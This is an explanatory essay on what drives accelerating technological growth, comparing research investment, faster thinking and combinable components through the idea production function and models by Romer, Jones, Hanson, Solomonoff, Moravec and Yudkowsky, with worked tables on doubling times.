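# Why technological growth accelerates: research investment, faster thinking or more components

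## What it means for technological progress to accelerate

Technological progress is growth in what people can make or do with a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Economists and forecasters disagree about what makes it speed up. Some attribute it to the people and money that go into research, others to the speed at which researchers think, and others to the growing stock of parts and ideas that inventors can combine into new ones. They therefore predict different results if a country doubled its research budget, or if a machine could do a year's thinking in a week.

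### Growth rates and rising growth rates

Acceleration, in the sense used here, is a rise in the growth rate, which is the yearly increase as a percentage of the current level. This standard, from growth theory, is stricter than that of ordinary speech, in which progress accelerates when there is more of it each year. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double (about 35 years at 2% a year). When growth accelerates, the doubling time shrinks. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level, so that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

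The table shows three imaginary technologies. Each starts at level 1 and initially grows at 1% a year. The numbers in brackets are the growth rates at each time.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1.0%) | 1.00 (1.0%) | 1.00 (1.0%) |
| 50 | 1.50 (0.67%) | 1.65 (1.0%) | 2.00 (2.0%) |
| 75 | 1.75 (0.57%) | 2.12 (1.0%) | 4.00 (4.0%) |
| 90 | 1.90 (0.53%) | 2.46 (1.0%) | 10.0 (10%) |
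| 99 | 1.99 (0.50%) | 2.69 (1.0%) | 100 (100%) |

The exponential technology doubles every 69 years. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. Its equation gives an infinite value in year 100, so it must stop describing any real technology by then. After ten years, though, the three technologies stand at 1.10, 1.105 and 1.11, and most real data could not reveal differences that small.

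Acceleration is easier to see in a long record and on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth makes a straight line and acceleration bends it upward. Whether growth appears to accelerate still depends heavily on the period chosen. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that US income per person has risen at a fairly stable 2% or so a year for the past 150 years, which is exponential growth without acceleration. But growth cannot have been that fast for very long. The newsletter Roots of Progress reproduces a calculation by the economist Paul Romer, who worked backwards from an income of $40,000 per person in 2000. If income had grown 2% a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to keep anyone alive. So the growth rate must have risen at some point, though the calculation doesn't show when,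 or whether it rose smoothly or in a jump.

### How to measure technology

The usual economic measure of technological progress is total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists subtract from output growth the part explained by more workers and machines, and attribute the rest to technology, along with anything else they left out. Because they infer productivity from a model, their estimates depend on the model's assumptions. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) discusses the choices involved: how much growth to credit to education, how to weigh labour against capital, whether to allow for badly allocated resources, and which output figures to use. These choices can change the estimate substantially. For example, one set of estimates puts Chinese productivity growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another, which starts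 from a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978, puts it at roughly zero.

Engineers can avoid much of this by measuring performance directly, for instance by counting the transistors on a chip, but each technology has its own curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, sorts the curves forecasters use into exponential curves, S-shaped curves that flatten towards a ceiling, and experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have already made. An S-curve is easy to mistake for a take-off because it climbs more steeply each year at first, but in its standard logistic form the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

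Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs are rated in Elo points, which are calculated from game results. To study the program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues converted these points into computing efficiency, meaning how much less computation a newer version needs to play equally well. By their conversion, a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling efficiency. A program that gained 99 points every year would therefore improve linearly in Elo and exponentially in efficiency. Both descriptions are correct, and the data may give no reason to prefer one unit, so anyone asking whether progress in chess programs accelerated has to choose a unit first.

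Patent counts change with patent law, so they are a less direct tally of inventions than they seem. Researchers have used them to measure both what goes into research and what comes out of it. Patent counts can also diverge from performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that performance kept improving exponentially in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially.

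Different measures of progress can give different results without any of them being wrong. From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, while US productivity growth, according to Jones, was flat or declining. Neither series shows acceleration, but progress was very fast by the first measure and rather slow by the second. Anyone who claims that technology is speeding up therefore needs to specify the measure and the period.

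### The idea production function

Most of the formal argument runs through one equation, which economists call the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ N^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount of new technology that appears per year. N is the number of researchers or, more broadly, research effort, meaning the people, equipment and money that go into finding new technology, adjusted for their prices. The constant δ sets the scale. The two exponents determine how strongly dA/dt depends on N and A.

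The duplication exponent λ is the percentage by which discovery rises when 1% more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If researchers repeat one another's work or get in each other's way, λ is below 1. At 0.5, doubling their number raises discovery by only 41%.

The knowledge exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes it as the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries give today's researchers better tools and theories, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders", but they also leave fewer easy problems to solve. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is.

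Now hold N fixed and divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is then δ N^λ A^(φ−1), and what happens as A rises depends on whether φ is above or below 1:

- With φ below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Progress continues, but it fades in percentage terms.
- With φ exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- With φ above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, and growth is hyperbolic.

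The table above uses this equation with δN^λ set to 0.01 and φ set to 0, 1 and 2. If φ is only slightly above 1, the explosion is very slow. From the same starting point, the equation reaches infinity after 1,000 years at φ = 1.1, compared with 100 years at φ = 2.

Growth can slow even when existing knowledge helps research. At φ = 0.5, doubling technology raises yearly discoveries by 41%, but they would have to double to keep the growth rate constant, so the rate falls by 29%. Some papers write the equation with β = 1 − φ because β tracks how hard it is to improve technology by a given percentage, and it can be positive even when φ is too.

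Romer's 1990 growth model in effect set φ to 1, which implies that the growth rate should rise as the number of researchers grows. Jones (1995) introduced the equation in its present form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* and argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this prediction. With φ below 1, steady growth requires ever more researchers. If N grows at n% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1−φ). For example, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, adding 1% more researchers every year sustains 2% growth.

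Better technology also makes an economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) therefore separates the direct effect of existing knowledge on discovery, with research spending held fixed, from the total effect once spending responds. The total effect equals the direct effect plus the product of two numbers, the percentage by which 1% more knowledge raises output and the percentage by which 1% more spending raises the rate of discovery. This total is the total feedback exponent, the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from 1% more technology once every feedback is counted. It replaces φ, and growth accelerates by itself when it exceeds 1. With made-up values of 0.5 for the direct effect, 1 for output and 0.6 for spending, the total is 0.5 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.1, so growth that would slow if research spending were fixed accelerates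 instead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for AI systems that help to improve AI. Their warning that the exponents can change as technology advances also applies beyond AI, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines that technology advances in steps, each taking twice as many inventor-years as the one before. If the number of inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step per century indefinitely. If their number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last. If the inventors are instead robots, and every step makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many, the work doubles while the workforce grows tenfold, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. The first step takes a century, the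 second 20 years, the third four years and the fourth less than one. If each step less than doubled the number of robots, progress would slow down.

### Three explanations

On the research-investment view, technological progress speeds up when more people and money go into research. Jones argues that people find ideas, and that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so a larger research community makes everyone richer. This explanation works through N. If the research workforce grows at a constant rate, technology will also grow at a constant rate in the long run. Lasting acceleration requires the workforce to grow at a rising rate, which happens if each advance sufficiently enlarges the population or economy that supplies researchers.

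The thinking-speed view starts from the fact that N counts researchers regardless of how fast they work. Cognitive speed is the amount of thinking a mind does per unit of calendar time, with its quality held fixed. It matters because much research has serial depth, meaning that it contains steps that each need the result of the one before, so extra people cannot start the later steps early. Doubling N multiplies discovery by 2^λ, whereas doubling the pace of everything a researcher does would double it. Faster thinking alone would not achieve this, because crops and clinical trials take time however fast researchers think. I. J. Good made a related argument in 1965, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good was writing about more capable minds, which are not necessarily faster.

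On the component view, the supply of possible inventions grows with the component pool, the stock of existing technologies and ideas that can be combined into new ones. Ten components make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the pairs, and combinations of three or more multiply faster still. Clancy notes that the number of possible combinations grows faster than exponentially. This is a reason to expect a high φ in the equation, perhaps one that rises with A. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof is said to have replied to one such calculation, "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" The number of combinations doesn't show how many are any good.

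### Inputs that rise together

All of these probably matter, and the Roots of Progress essay makes a good case that research spending, scientific knowledge, industry, communications, markets and institutions have each strengthened the others. This makes it hard to measure how much each contributes. Researchers, tools, components and elapsed time have all increased together, so a trend line that fits one of them will tend to fit the rest.

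US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. When both series grow at constant rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ), here 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Many pairs of exponents give this ratio, and they can differ even in the sign of φ. If λ is 1, so that researchers never duplicate one another's work, φ must be about −2.7, which means past discoveries make new ones much harder. If λ is 0.2, φ is about +0.3, which means past discoveries help.

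Real series fluctuate, but the fluctuations provide only a little information. Erdil and colleagues put the correlation between US productivity and the number of researchers at 0.974. By their rule of thumb, that makes 67 yearly observations worth about three for telling λ and φ apart. When they fitted the equation anyway, they could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. The sensible reading is that anyone who thinks research drove US productivity must have reasons from outside this dataset, not that research is useless.

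The same problem arises in the study of single products. The experience curve, or Wright's law, says that a product's cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. A rival rule, a generalised Moore's law, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 51 products and technologies and found that they tend to forecast about equally well. This is because the two rules predict the same fall in cost when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. For example, if it grows by 20% a year and each 1% of extra production takes 0.3% off the cost, then cost falls by about 6% a year, as it would under a time trend of 6%. Falling costs may also cause cumulative production to rise, since a cheaper product sells more.

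Cognitive speed presents the opposite problem. As far as anyone knows, the speed of the human brain has hardly changed over recorded history, so there is almost no variation to compare with the growth of technology.

The explanations can be told apart when one input changes and the others do not. Lafond and colleagues show that, if experience does lower costs, estimates of its effect become more precise the more its growth fluctuates, but in most of their data it barely fluctuates. War production is one of the exceptions. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites work on military products in the Second World War which found that experience and a time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Even there, the time trend lumps together any other causes, which could include research, better machine tools and ideas from other industries.

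## The case for investment in research

The idea that investment determines how fast an economy grows goes back to Adam Smith, according to Romer (1990). For a long time, economists mostly took this to mean investment in machines and buildings. In the 1950s, Robert Solow calculated how much of US growth these could explain, as described in *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory. Between 1909 and 1949, output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain to technology, but his model took technology as given and didn't explain where it comes from. On the research-investment view, most of it comes from people who look for it deliberately, usually because someone pays them to.

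### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built this view into a growth model. He starts from the fact that every factory can use the same design, while a machine can only be in one factory. He gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 disks a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory could make, then doubling every input, including design time, would yield twice as many disks, each holding one and a half times as much, so total storage would triple.

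A firm that sold each disk for only what it cost to make one more would never recover the cost of the design. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents, which let them charge more. A patent on a widget stops other people from making widgets, but it doesn't stop them from reading the patent and learning something that helps them invent another product. Because inventors aren't paid for that help, the market in Romer's model devotes too little skilled labour to research.

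Romer's model sets both λ and φ to 1, so technology grows at the rate δN, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles that rate. N is the number of educated people working in research, so Romer denied that a large population is enough for growth. He also concluded that opening a country to trade raises its growth rate, because a larger market makes research more profitable.

Romer acknowledged that much depends on φ being exactly 1. He described unbounded growth as "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that whether research opportunities run out is an empirical question, and that he saw no sign in recent history that they were.

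### Jones's objection and his repair

In 1995, Jones pointed out that recent history contained evidence against the model. According to figures he cited, which *Draft for comment* quotes, the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987. With φ at 1 and no duplication, this fivefold increase should have raised growth from 2% to 10%, but growth came nowhere near 10%.

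Jones's repair was to let φ be less than 1, so that steady growth requires ever more researchers. His formula for the steady rate follows from the growth rate of technology:

g = δ N^λ A^(φ−1)

If researcher numbers grow at rate n, N^λ grows at λn. With φ below 1, A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1−φ)g. The growth rate stays constant when these cancel out, so that λn = (1−φ)g. This gives the steady rate:

g = λn/(1−φ)

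If λ = 1, φ = −1 and n = 4%, steady growth is 4%/2, or 2% a year, and technology doubles about every 35 years. Because φ is −1, each doubling halves the number of discoveries a researcher makes per year, while maintaining 2% growth takes twice as many discoveries. The economy therefore needs four times as many researchers, which it has after 35 years of 4% growth in the research workforce. If technology grew faster than 2%, the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth would rise faster than the workforce, and growth would fall back.

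The table shows two changes to this economy. In the first, the number of researchers doubles overnight and then continues to grow at 4% a year. In the second, the growth rate of researcher numbers rises permanently from 4% to 6% a year. The "gain" columns compare the level of technology with what it would have been without the change.

| Years after the change | Growth, one-off doubling | Gain, one-off doubling | Growth, n raised to 6% | Gain, n raised to 6% |
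|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 15% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 28% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 37% | 2.9% | 36% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 41% | 3.0% | 122% |

The one-off doubling raises the growth rate immediately, but the extra growth fades, leaving the technology level about 41% higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. The rise in n has a growth effect because it permanently raises the growth rate from 2% to 3%, but growth stops accelerating once the rate gets close to 3%.

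A temporary boost to growth can take a long time to fade. Jones calculates how quickly growth would return to a steady rate of 1% after being pushed up to 2%. Half the excess is gone after 14 years if φ is −2, his rough estimate for the US economy, but only after 203 years if φ is 0.8, his estimate for computer chips. For anyone planning a research budget, the slower decline is effectively permanent.

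In the long run, though, n can't exceed the population's growth rate, because at most everyone can become a researcher. Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute for more researchers. Twenty years of schooling multiply a person's productivity as a researcher by some fixed factor, but the next generation needs the same twenty years to get the same factor. For researchers' quality to grow exponentially, people would have to learn twice as much per hour if their parents knew twice as much.

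*New results and a model of scale effects on growth* describes a second family of models, called Schumpeterian, built by economists who did not accept Jones's solution to the same objection. In these models, a growing economy spreads its researchers over a growing number of products, so the number working on each product stays constant, and so does the growth rate. Putting more researchers on every product would still raise growth permanently. Jones replies that research on individual products also seems to need more and more effort for each percentage gain.

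### Where US growth came from

If long-run growth depends on population, it may seem odd that US income per person has risen by 2% a year while the population has grown by only about 1%. Jones (2002) argued that the country has benefited from changes that can't continue. For example, the share of US workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. His later accounting for the period since the 1950s divides the 2% as follows.

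| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |
| Better matching of people to jobs | 0.3 | At best, everyone ends up in the right job |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100% |
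| Population growth | 0.3 | It can continue only while the population grows |

The education figure is fairly solid. Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the 20th century, and each extra year raises a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7%. The figure for job matching is less certain. Jones "pencilled in" that number, mainly from research on declining discrimination against women and Black Americans.

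The split between research share and population depends on the assumed value of λ/(1−φ). After subtracting everything else, Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas. He assumes the ratio is a third, so a labour force growing at 1% a year contributes about 0.3 points and the rising research share contributes the rest. If the ratio were a half, each would contribute 0.5 points. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) estimates the ratio at 0.38, by dividing the 1.61% annual growth in the stock of ideas by the 4.2% annual growth in research effort. With any of these ratios, population growth supplies no more than a quarter of the 2%.

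*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) concludes that about 85% of US growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, and that the long-run component may be only about 0.3% a year. Investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1% of US output in the 1930s to more than 6% in recent years, and this share has to level off eventually. Education levels have already almost stopped rising. Fertility in high-income countries is 1.7 children per woman, which is too low to keep their populations constant. But China and India are adding researchers, and many talented people still never get the chance to become inventors. Women made up only 12% of US inventors in 2020, up from 4% in 1976. These sources of talent could support growth for decades, but they are also finite.

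Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. This divides the growth differently from the earlier accounting but is compatible with it, because machines improve through research in their model. The estimate is preliminary. To measure which tasks machines had taken over in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked an AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, and they call this measurement "heroic".

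### When growth pays for more research

A richer economy can spend more on research, but reinvestment alone doesn't raise the growth rate. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of someone who owns bonds paying 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest. The investment grows by 4% a year, however large it gets. For technology's growth rate to rise, the total feedback exponent has to exceed 1.

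Whether research investment accelerates growth depends first on whether money can buy more research effort. In Jones's model, more money doesn't increase the population, so a country that becomes twice as rich can either move workers into research from other jobs, which is a temporary source of growth, or pay the same researchers more. Before industrialisation, richer societies tended to have more people. Michael Kremer's model of long-run growth relies on that link, which no longer holds.

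Instruments, computers and robots are different, because a country that becomes richer can build more of them. Suppose that research consisted entirely of such things, and that a fixed share of output went to research. Keep λ = 1 and φ = −1 from the worked example. The total feedback exponent is then −1 plus the percentage by which 1% more technology raises output, so growth accelerates only if that percentage is above 2. The direct effect might be 1%, but some of the extra output goes into new machines, which raise output again. In the model used by *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, this multiplies the effect by 1/(1−α), where α is the share of income that goes to capital (machines and buildings) instead of workers:

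- If α is one third, 1% more technology eventually raises output by 1.5%. The total is 0.5, and growth fades.
- If α is one half, output rises by 2%. The total is exactly 1, and growth is steady.
- If α is two thirds, output rises by 3%. The total is 2, and growth accelerates without limit.

Growth can accelerate even though new technology makes research harder, as long as machines do enough of the work. But machines have been taking over work since the industrial revolution, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* notes that both growth rates and capital's share of income have been relatively stable. Jones similarly points out that steam engines, electricity and semiconductors did not raise US growth above its 2% trend for long. He suggests that each new technology may have kept growth from slowing.

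One reason technological growth doesn't accelerate may be that research contains tasks nobody has automated. Clancy extends his parable of human and robot inventors to this case. Each step still takes twice as much work as the last and the population grows by 0.7% a year, but every task is essential, and robots take over only 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year. The number of people available for each remaining task then grows by 3% a year, so every step takes about 23 years. Growth is faster than it would be without robots, but it doesn't accelerate. It could accelerate if robots could make up for the missing human work by doing more of something else, such as analysing existing data instead of collecting new data.

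In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas speed up automation, which speeds up the discovery of more ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the equations reach infinity around 2060. The difference comes mostly from how soon machines take over the last tasks that hold back the rest of the economy.

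### Copying workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (first announced as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, 1998), Hanson models an economy in which machines can do any job that people do. Each machine worker is equivalent to a human worker, and the argument doesn't require it to think faster. But investors can build more machine workers whenever the wages a machine earns would cover its cost.

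Hanson starts with an economy in which human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. The population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 34.7% a year. While machine workers are too expensive to build, the growth rate is:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

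Once investors find machine workers worth building, labour behaves like computer equipment, and its weight of 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator of the growth rate rises fivefold because falling computer prices now apply to 27% of production instead of 2%, and the denominator falls by about half because the economy can reinvest its output in almost everything it needs, including workers. If some jobs remained exclusively human, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months.

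Most of the tenfold increase comes from the continuing fall in computer prices, not from copying workers, and Hanson assumes this technological progress from the start. If computer prices stayed constant, the same equations would give 2.9% growth before the change and 4.3% after it. He also assumes that new capital is available instantly. In an economy that doubles every 18 months, even a one-year delay in building a factory would matter a lot.

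In Hanson's main model, growth also moves from one steady rate to another rather than accelerating indefinitely. He does get continual acceleration when he assumes that technology improves with production experience, but that version is extremely sensitive to the weight of human labour. If the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate exists. It would be hard to base a forecast on a model whose results change so much with such small changes in one parameter.

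### Whether investment causes progress or follows it

Firms pay for research when they expect it to succeed, so rising research budgets might be a result of progress, as earlier discoveries open up new possibilities. Romer's model includes this response, since skilled people would leave research for manufacturing if research stopped becoming more productive as knowledge grew. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, similarly writes that technology determines the demand for investment capital, while human nature determines the supply.

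Recent US data are consistent with causation in either direction between research and productivity growth. Research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. Productivity growth in private business roughly halved after 2003. Jones suggests that the slower growth in researchers may help to explain the productivity slowdown. But firms may equally have hired fewer researchers because they had fewer promising projects.

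Defenders of the investment view can reply that research spending may respond to technical opportunity and still cause growth. Farmers plant more when they expect a good season, but the harvest still depends on what they plant. To test this, we can look at what happens when research spending changes for reasons unrelated to technical opportunity, such as market size. *Growth Without Scale Effects* points out that a larger economy offers more profit to a successful innovator, which should lead to more research even if discoveries are no easier to make. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, markets and research both expanded after the war, but growth stagnated or declined. Jones's model can account for this, since it implies that growth would have fallen further without the extra research, but we can't check this directly because nobody observed the economy without that research.

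Opportunities also don't always attract investment. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, long before most people saw their value, and lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart's team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, much of the effort behind new technology never appears in a research budget. Jones likewise suspects that official figures undercount research, for example by leaving out most of the work of starting a new firm. A large increase in a measured research budget may therefore be only a small increase in the total effort behind new technology.

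## The case for faster thinking

People can hire more researchers to work on a problem, but they can't yet hire researchers who think twice as fast as normal, so there is almost no historical evidence for the effect of faster thinking. Supporters of the idea argue mainly from a thought experiment about computers that design better computers. If each generation of computers thinks faster than the last, it should finish the next design sooner.

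### From more machines to faster machines

An early version of the argument was really about numbers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that could do the work of human computer scientists. He assumed that the existing community of scientists doubles the computing power a dollar buys every four years, and that a community twice as large would do it in two. His model has two equations:

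dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the original human community counted as 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on new machines. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant A is 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1.

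As more machines make computing cheaper, the same money buys more of them. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.6 years with R at 1, after 11.1 years with R at 0.1, and after 21.5 years with R at 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon make up for a small budget. He took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down first, but with R at 0.1 he still thought a hundredfold expansion very likely within the 11 years.

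This model doesn't require anything to think faster than a person. In the idea production function, c would be N, with λ = 1, so ten machines contribute exactly as much as one machine ten times as fast.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec also lumped speed and numbers together. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their power, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. If both contribute, growth looks like Moore's law until the computers' share becomes large.

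Moravec thought his first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. He tried weaker versions and found that growth still reached infinity in finite time when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but was only exponential when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) covered the cases in between and found that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, as in the idea production function.

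The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion" in which machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. He distinguishes this from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, since he doesn't count a mind that is only faster as more intelligent. They could also happen together. If each generation took two years of thinking to produce, and was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations would in theory fit into four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to prevent that, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near them.

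### Eighteen months, then nine

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recalls in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he once questioned the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law. The chart marked the dates when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend wouldn't change once minds that powerful were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the designers' abilities.

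Yudkowsky found this coincidence hard to believe. Chip progress depends on engineers' work rather than on calendar time, so faster engineers should improve chips faster. Suppose that engineers who think at a constant speed double chip speed every 18 months. If the engineers ran as software on the chips, the first doubling would still take 18 months. They would then think twice as fast, so the second would take nine months and the third four and a half. The infinite series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so any number of doublings would fit within that time.

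In the continuous version, x is the number of months of work the engineers have experienced and t is the number of calendar months:

dx/dt = 2^(x/18)

The right-hand side is chip speed, which doubles with every 18 months of work as the engineers experience it. Solving the equation gives a chip speed of 1/(1 − t ln 2/18), which reaches infinity when t is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This is sooner than 36 months because the engineers get faster continuously instead of waiting for each new generation of chips, so their first doubling takes 13 months.

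The total feedback exponent is another way to express this calculation. With engineers of constant speed, chip speed s grows at a rate proportional to s, so the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. When the engineers run on the chips, they work s times as fast, so the rate becomes proportional to s². The exponent is then 2, and growth is hyperbolic.

Yudkowsky claims only that chips would improve much faster than the old trend. He doesn't believe the figure of 36 months, or even that the curve would be hyperbolic. Chips might become harder to improve later, but he sees no reason why this should happen just as machines take over the research. More broadly, he argues that a trend can change when its causes do, which economists call the Lucas critique.

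Yudkowsky also estimates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times as fast as ours. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. At a million times our speed, a year's thought would take 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. It would be odd if such minds still needed 18 months to design a chip. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) likewise finds that current computation is far from the physical limits on speed. But these limits show only what is possible, and give no reason to think that each step towards them will be quicker than the last.

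### Why a faster researcher might beat two

On the argument so far, a hundred extra researchers might do as well as researchers who are a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky prefers speed because of serial depth. He treats time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another. For example, nobody could have developed the transistor at the same time as others were discovering electricity.

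Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 months. The first 20 months of work have to be done in sequence, and the other 80 can then be divided among several researchers. Ten researchers would need 20 + 8 = 28 months, and a thousand would still need slightly more than 20. One researcher who does everything ten times as fast would need ten months.

Computer scientists see the same asymmetry in processors. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always true. If both options cost the same, the fast processor is at least as good.

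A human neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so a mental process that takes a second can contain at most about a hundred steps in sequence, even though billions of neurons may be active. Computers can perform far more steps in sequence in the same time. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor could carry out about a hundred times as many operations in sequence in one day. But each operation is much simpler than a remark, so we can't infer from the comparison how fast a machine would think.

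Yudkowsky points out that Intel has not tried to produce new chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff. Research costs Intel about 17% of its sales, so doubling it would be difficult but possible. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expects its best future discoveries to depend on discoveries it has yet to make. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel may instead be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Intel's choice would also make sense if extra researchers mostly duplicated one another's work, so it is only weak evidence for the importance of serial depth in particular.

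Yudkowsky ranked larger and faster minds above more minds, and better-designed minds above both. He therefore thought Hanson's model of copied workers left out most of the likely gains. Hanson replied that a modeler can leave something out without thinking it negligible.

Yudkowsky believes that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he admits that he is judging most fields from a distance. This would support the ranking if the cause were serial depth, but he mostly blames the bureaucracy and habits of human science, which might not affect machines. If he is right, a million copied machine researchers might do much better than a million human ones, and speed would lose some of its advantage.

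### Time spent waiting

Engineers who think a thousand times as fast still have to wait for someone to build the chip factory. Suppose that a share w of the original 18 months goes on experiments and construction, which take the same time however fast anyone thinks. After k doublings of thinking speed, the next doubling takes:

18(w + (1 − w)/2^k) months

The first doubling has k = 0 and takes 18 months whatever w is. The table shows what happens after that.

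| Share spent waiting (w) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Shortest possible doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 1.1 months | 0.04 months | 36 months | No minimum |
| 1% | 9.1 months | 1.3 months | 0.2 months | 37 months | 0.18 months |
| 10% | 9.9 months | 2.8 months | 1.8 months | 50 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 13.5 months | 9.6 months | 9.0 months | 108 months | 9 months |

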